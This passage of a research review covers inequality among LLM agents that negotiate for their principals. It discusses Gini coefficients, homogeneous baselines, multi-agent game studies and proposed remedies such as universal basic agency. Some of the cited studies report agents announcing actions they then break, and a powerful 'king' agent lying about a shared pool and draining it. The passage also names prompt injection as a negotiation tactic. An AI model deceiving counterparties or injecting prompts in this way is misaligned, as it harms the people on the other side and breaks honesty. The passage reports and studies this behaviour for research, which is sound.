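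PieArena's rankings fit this pattern. Zhu and colleagues ranked models with scaffolds separately from models without them, and the weaker models placed higher in the scaffolded ranking even though their rivals also had scaffolds. Nobody has shown the same for training. Bergemann and colleagues trained only small models, and the owner of a larger model could train it on the same demonstrations and perhaps see a greater improvement.

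Prompt injection would lose its value once the other side had a defence, and an aggressive opening would be worth less if the other side opened just as aggressively. Instructions that keep negotiations from failing hold their value longer, because the other side also gains from a deal and has no reason to counter them.

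## Inequality in groups that mix capability levels

When three or more agents negotiate, a weak agent may face several stronger ones at once. It may also benefit from them if they propose deals that a group of weak agents would have missed. To find out whether the stronger agents help or hurt it, researchers need to know both how unequal the payoffs are and what each agent would have earned in a different group.

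### The Gini coefficient

Researchers usually measure inequality within a group with the Gini coefficient. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, calculate it as

G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2 × n² × x̄)

where x_i is the payoff of agent i, n is the number of agents and x̄ is their average payoff. If four agents earn 25 each, all the differences are 0, so G is 0. Now suppose they earn 32, 32, 18 and 18. Each high earner differs by 14 from each low earner, which makes four pairs. The sum counts every pair twice, so it comes to 8 × 14 = 112. The denominator is 2 × 16 × 25 = 800, and G = 112/800 = 0.14. If one agent earned 100 and the others nothing, G would be 0.75, the highest possible value for four agents.

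Doubling every payoff leaves G unchanged, so researchers can compare groups that earn very different amounts. But G is 0.14 whether the strong agents earned 32 and the weak ones 18 or the other way round, so it does not show which agents earned more.

### Two baselines for a mixed group

Suppose the strong agents earned 32 each, when an even split would give everyone 25. These payoffs could have come about in different ways, depending on what the agents earn in homogeneous groups, so they don't show that the strong agents took 7 from each weak agent.

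| Strong agents among themselves | Weak agents among themselves | Mixed group | Effect of mixing on a weak agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 each | 18 each | 32, 32, 18, 18 | None |
| 25 each | 25 each | 32, 32, 18, 18 | Loses 7 |
| 36 each | 12 each | 32, 32, 18, 18 | Gains 6 |

G is 0 in every homogeneous group and 0.14 in every mixed one. In the first row, the mixed group is more unequal even though each agent earns the same as it would in a homogeneous group. In the third, the weak agents earn more in the mixed group. Only the second row is consistent with strong agents exploiting weak ones. A sound test for exploitation therefore needs to compare the mixed group with both homogeneous groups, to show whether weak agents lose and strong agents gain from mixing.

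Liang and Xu ran both baselines for two agents. In self-play, a model's share of the surplus always averages 50% over the two roles. Against GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini averaged about 41.5%. Mixed pairs created as much surplus as homogeneous ones, so GPT-5-mini's principal earned less against the stronger model than it would have against another copy of GPT-5-mini.

Project Deal's results show that Haiku users would have done better with Opus. They don't show whether Haiku users would have done better in a market without Opus agents, because the project had no market in which everyone used Haiku.

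### Five agents in repeated games

Among studies with more than two agents, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full test. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Each model played among copies of itself, and in other groups one or two members were replaced with another model. Every arrangement was run 20 times. In each round the agents planned privately, announced in turn what they would do, and then chose their actions, which did not have to match their announcements. The agents did not haggle, but they tried to influence each other with what they said.

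Three of the games show that the Gini coefficient can be misleading. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. Ordering the expensive dish raises a diner's own payoff by 3.8 and lowers each of the others' by 1.2. Each diner earns 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. In El Farol Bar, going out is fun only if fewer than half of the group go. In Weakest Link, making an effort lowers a player's own payoff, and the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group.

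The table gives average payoffs per round for groups of five agents in which the agent that announced first ran on one model and the other four ran on another. The last column is calculated from these averages.

| Game | Single agent | Same model in its own group | Each of the other four | Same model in its own group | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Llama: 0.82 | 2.99 | GPT: 2.37 | 2.00 | 0.12 |
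| El Farol Bar | Claude: 7.40 | 0.71 | Llama: 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| Weakest Link | Claude: 1.45 | 5.00 | GPT: 1.53 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

El Farol Bar produced by far the most unequal group, but no agent earned less than it does in a group of its own model. Llama agents stay at home and earn almost nothing even in all-Llama groups, so they left the bar free for Claude. In Weakest Link the payoffs were nearly equal, but Claude earned 71% less than in an all-Claude group. Only the Diner's Dilemma looks like exploitation, because the Llama agent earned 73% less than in an all-Llama group while the GPT agents gained. The Gini coefficient for that group is lower than in the example with 32 and 18.

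Shi and colleagues attribute the Diner's Dilemma result to how the models treat announcements. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others said they would, while GPT and Claude treated such statements as non-binding. The averages are consistent with Llama ordering the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds while the GPT agents always ordered the expensive one. Hearing more announcements lowered Llama's payoff, which was only 0.23 when it announced last.

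Llama 4 Maverick is older and generally weaker than the other two models, so this could be an effect of capability. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are closer in strength, and both earned 2.00 in groups that mixed the two. But the three models also come from three providers, and the pattern was not stable. When two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the Llamas averaged 4.38 and the GPTs 1.53. The gaps also depended on the game, and were at most 0.45 in a public goods game. Shi and colleagues describe the gaps in El Farol Bar as minimal too, but their detailed results include several above 6.

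### Coalitions and focal points

Zhang and colleagues tested capability more directly, with up to ten agents in their three negotiation games. Preliminary results in the thesis suggest that with more than two agents, the more capable ones can keep their advantage, and sometimes increase it, through coalitions and focal points.

Coalitions could increase a more capable agent's advantage. Suppose three agents divide 100 by majority vote. Two of them can take 50 each and leave the third with nothing. The third can then offer one of them 60 and keep 40, so no coalition is stable. An agent that quickly spots such offers will often be on the winning side, while one that waits for an invitation may repeatedly end up with nothing. In a two-agent negotiation, by contrast, even a poor negotiator can refuse a deal, which leaves both sides with nothing.

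A focal point is an option that stands out to everyone, such as an equal split or the first complete draft of a treaty. Ten agents may have hundreds of acceptable treaties to choose from and little time to compare them, so they may settle on the one that stands out. An agent that can write a clear, plausible draft early can choose a version that favours its principal.

These mechanisms are possible, but the thesis abstract gives no figures for how much they matter. An advantage that merely persists in a larger group also fits the first row of the baselines table, where strong agents earn more everywhere without taking anything from weak ones.

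Coalitions may also break up more easily in mixed groups. In *NomicLaw* (2025), agents proposed rules and voted on them. Groups of different models retaliated less and changed voting blocs more often than groups of identical models. If agents behave the same way when they bargain, a weak agent left out of one coalition may be able to join the next. However, this comparison doesn't cover payoffs.

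*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) has a suitable design for two agents because it compares strong–weak pairs with homogeneous pairs of each model. However, it measures performance on joint tasks, so there are no gains for the agents to divide. The mixed pairs' results were closer to the stronger model's than to the midpoint between the two models, but on most tasks they were worse than the better homogeneous pair's.

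A mixed market does not always favour the most capable model either. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), many models bid for work in one simulated labour market. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, won the largest market share, about 15%, by aggressively underbidding its rivals. However, a model that wins jobs by charging little may profit less than one that wins fewer jobs.

Very few studies directly address this question. Shi and colleagues report payoffs for mixed groups and for both homogeneous baselines, but in games without bargaining. Zhang and colleagues study bargaining, but their findings for larger groups are preliminary. No published experiment seems to combine bargaining among three or more agents, a clear capability gap between models from one provider, and both homogeneous baselines.

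### Inequality among identical models

Payoffs can be unequal even when every agent runs on the same model. García and colleagues repeated a 2024 benchmark in which six parties negotiate over the building of a sports complex. The parties must settle five issues, such as damage to the environment and compensation for other cities, and each party has its own scores for the options. The developer proposes the final deal, which passes if at least five parties reach their minimum scores, including the developer and a second party with a veto.

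With GPT-4o mini in every role, the Gini coefficient was between 0.11 and 0.15, depending on how the prompts told the agents to reason. This is about the same as in the example with 32 and 18, although there was no capability gap. Most of this inequality comes from the game itself. Of the 720 possible deals, 77 were acceptable, and a developer that picked one of them at random would have produced a coefficient of 0.14 on average.

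The developer also had most of the power. Software cast the other five parties' votes and accepted any deal that met their minimum scores, so their agents could only try to persuade the developer to offer more. The developer's agent succeeded at least as often when it wrote the deal without hearing from the others, and the coefficient was then 0.11 to 0.13. A stronger model representing one of the other parties would therefore have had little opportunity to earn more.

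These coefficients come from only ten negotiations per version, and they compare points that the parties count on different scales. If four parties have 25 points each and one of them doubles its scale, the coefficient rises from 0 to 0.15 even though the deal is the same.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave identical agents unequal power. Four agents draw money from a shared pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. In each round an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves. An agent that takes $3 therefore gains $0.25 ($1 minus $0.75), while each of the others loses $0.75.

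In the basic game, all four agents choose at the same time and may take up to $30 each. A "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and may take everything that remains. In the final version, only the king sees the size of the pool and can lie to the others about it. The table shows results averaged across six models.

| Game | Gini | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
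| Equal power | 0.01 | $912 |
| Boss | 0.05 | $625 |
| King | 0.11 | $308 |
| King who can lie about the pool | 0.21 | $260 |

Position alone thus made the payoffs unequal, but the powerful agent often ended up worse off too. With GPT-4o-mini in every role, the king emptied the pool in the first round and the group earned $42 in total. With equal power, each agent earned about $258, far more than the king would have earned even if it had received the whole $42.

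The role names did not cause this, since two models behaved almost exactly as before when Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels. Misunderstanding the rules does not explain it either, since GPT-4o-mini correctly answered all 50 test questions about sustainable amounts. More capable models were not always more restrained. GPT-5's group survived all 12 rounds with a boss but fewer than four on average with a king, while GPT-4o's group survived with either. Borah ran each game only five times per model. He left groups of different models for future work, so it remains unknown whether a strong model would protect itself better as a peasant.

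### What the agents know and who moves first

Erdogan and colleagues found even larger differences between identical agents when they negotiated over a single price. In one version, two copies of GPT-5.1 knew each other's exact cost and value, and one made a single offer that the other had to accept or refuse. Sellers got 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when the buyer did. When the agents could exchange up to six messages, the seller got 74.5% when it went first and 32.6% when the buyer did.

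Information also changed how buyers and sellers split the gains. The researchers ran auctions with three buyers and three sellers, each of whom submitted one price. The sellers' share fell when only the buyers knew everyone's exact values and costs, and rose when only the sellers knew them. This held for all four models tested. A principal with better information can therefore gain an advantage without a better model.

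Agents often gained less in total when they all knew one another's exact costs and values. Suppose a seller with a cost of 40 knows that the buyer values the item at 80, and the buyer knows the seller's cost. The seller may ask for 70 and the buyer may offer 50, so they fail to trade, although both would gain at a price of 60. In auctions among copies of Claude Opus 5.5, total gains were 94.6% of the maximum when agents knew only how the others ranked, but 64.1% when they knew the exact figures.

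Results from groups of identical models did not always predict how mixed groups behaved. Erdogan and colleagues had one model play all the buyers and another all the sellers, using every pairing of four models: Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.1. Exact information lowered the total gains in all six pairings, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. When each of ten models negotiated with copies of itself, only Gemini had benefited from exact information.

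In price negotiations between different models, the effect of disclosing exact information on equality depended on the size of the surplus. Equality was scored from 0 to 1, with 1 for an equal split, lower scores for more lopsided splits, and 0 for no deal. When the surplus was small, exact information raised the score in all six pairings. When it was large, exact information lowered the score by 0.13 to 0.28 in the three pairings that included GPT-5.1. As in the resource exchanges, these averages do not show which model gained.

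### Agents as a source of inequality between people

Capability gaps between agents matter because the agents represent people with unequal means. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways people's access to agents can differ. Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all, which depends on price, language, skill and whether a provider offers one. Quality covers the model's intelligence, speed and reliability, the tools and data it can use, and its disposition, such as how aggressively it bargains. Quantity is the number of agents a person can run at once.

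The experiments on capability gaps cover only part of what Sharp and colleagues call quality. Quantity could matter just as much in a market. A buyer with 50 agents can get quotes from 50 sellers at once and use the best quote to bargain with the other sellers. In the Nash solution, this improves the buyer's reservation value, so the buyer gets a better price even if each agent is mediocre.

More agents do not always bring a higher payoff for each principal, though. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which three models advise five, four and one of ten players. The model with five players earns slightly more in total, but the one with four earns the most per player. Its four players are exactly enough to form a winning group, and a fifth would only reduce each player's share.

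Sharp and colleagues give several reasons to expect wider gaps. Providers charge more for their best models, and large firms can use their own data to improve their agents, which attracts more customers and brings in more data. A firm's agent could also use pressure and hidden information against consumers on a scale that no sales team could match. People with few alternatives may depend most on their agents and suffer most when those agents perform badly. In Project Deal, people with weaker agents got worse prices and showed no clear sign of noticing, which supports part of this case.

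Gaps may also narrow. If AI prices keep falling, small firms could do work that used to require a large staff, and people with little money could get help with forms, benefits and legal problems. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), Pattison, Boulos and colleagues argue that agents could give ordinary users the kind of help that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now give mainly to the wealthy. An agent could compare prices, challenge unfair charges and negotiate terms that most people now accept.

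The evidence for this second case is less direct. Several studies found that AI tools helped inexperienced workers most, but Sharp and colleagues doubt this will still hold when agents do whole jobs with little human input. The rapid spread of ChatGPT in low- and middle-income countries shows that many people can access AI, but it doesn't show that they get equally good results.

Both cases could be right, because they use different comparisons. Suppose a poor tenant gains 5 by negotiating a lease alone, while a rich one gains 15 with a broker. If a basic agent raises the poor tenant's gain to 12 and a premium agent raises the rich tenant's to 18, the gap shrinks from 10 to 6. The agents have reduced inequality between the tenants, although the remaining gap comes from the difference in the agents' quality. If the landlord also has a premium agent, both tenants may gain less.

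### Proposed remedies

Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that everyone is entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others have better agents or more of them. Under this idea, an agent is what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever their aims in life. A government could offer a public agent or subsidise private ones. A single public provider could lock users in and weaken competition, and Sharp and colleagues note that governments have a mixed record with digital services.

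The bargaining experiments suggest that giving everyone at least a reasonably capable model would spare people the frequent failed deals of a model like GPT-4o-mini, and that automatic checks against loss-making deals would prevent many of the most expensive mistakes. But the best models would probably still get a larger share.

A public agent is of little use if websites block it. Pattison and colleagues note that many platforms block agents through technical barriers or their terms of service, often without telling users. They propose that people who are entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent that identifies itself. Under their proposal, platforms could restrict agents only to prevent specific harms, and only by the least restrictive means. This would address availability, but wealthier users could still use better agents.

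Governments could also limit the advantage directly, for example by capping the power of agents or redistributing computing capacity. Sharp and colleagues warn that caps could hold back innovation and that redistribution could take resources from valuable large projects. They add that early rules rest on little evidence, but waiting may let the advantages become entrenched. They therefore want researchers to track how free and premium agents perform against each other, and how the use of agents varies with income.

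Market operators could change the rules of the negotiation instead. Erdogan and colleagues tested a mediator, a third copy of the model that proposed an exchange for both sides to accept or reject. When the mediator knew the exact values, the agents realised nearly all of the possible gains, but direct negotiation went better when the agents knew only each other's rankings. The researchers told the mediator to maximise the total gain, not to divide it evenly, and they supplied the true values, which real principals would have a reason to exaggerate.

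Binding contracts may also reduce inequality. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents played a board game in which some boards favoured one player. Contracts on those boards mainly benefited the player in the weaker position. This is evidence about unequal positions, and contracts might work differently when one agent is better at drafting them.

Matching agents of similar capability is another possible remedy, though Sharp and colleagues do not propose it. The best evidence for it is that GPT-5-mini got a smaller share of the surplus against GPT-5.2 than against a copy of itself. But weak agents may create less surplus among themselves, as the baseline models did in Liang and Xu's negotiations. Matching would also remove benefits like those in Weakest Link, where the GPT agents earned more than twice as much with a Claude agent in the group as without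 one.

Matching would also be hard to carry out. General ratings are a poor guide to bargaining skill across providers, so two agents with equal ratings could still be badly matched. The operator would have to know which model each agent ran on, and principals with strong agents might conceal this to get easier opponents. Matching would reduce the choice of partners too. Someone who wants a particular apartment can't switch to another landlord because this one has a better agent.
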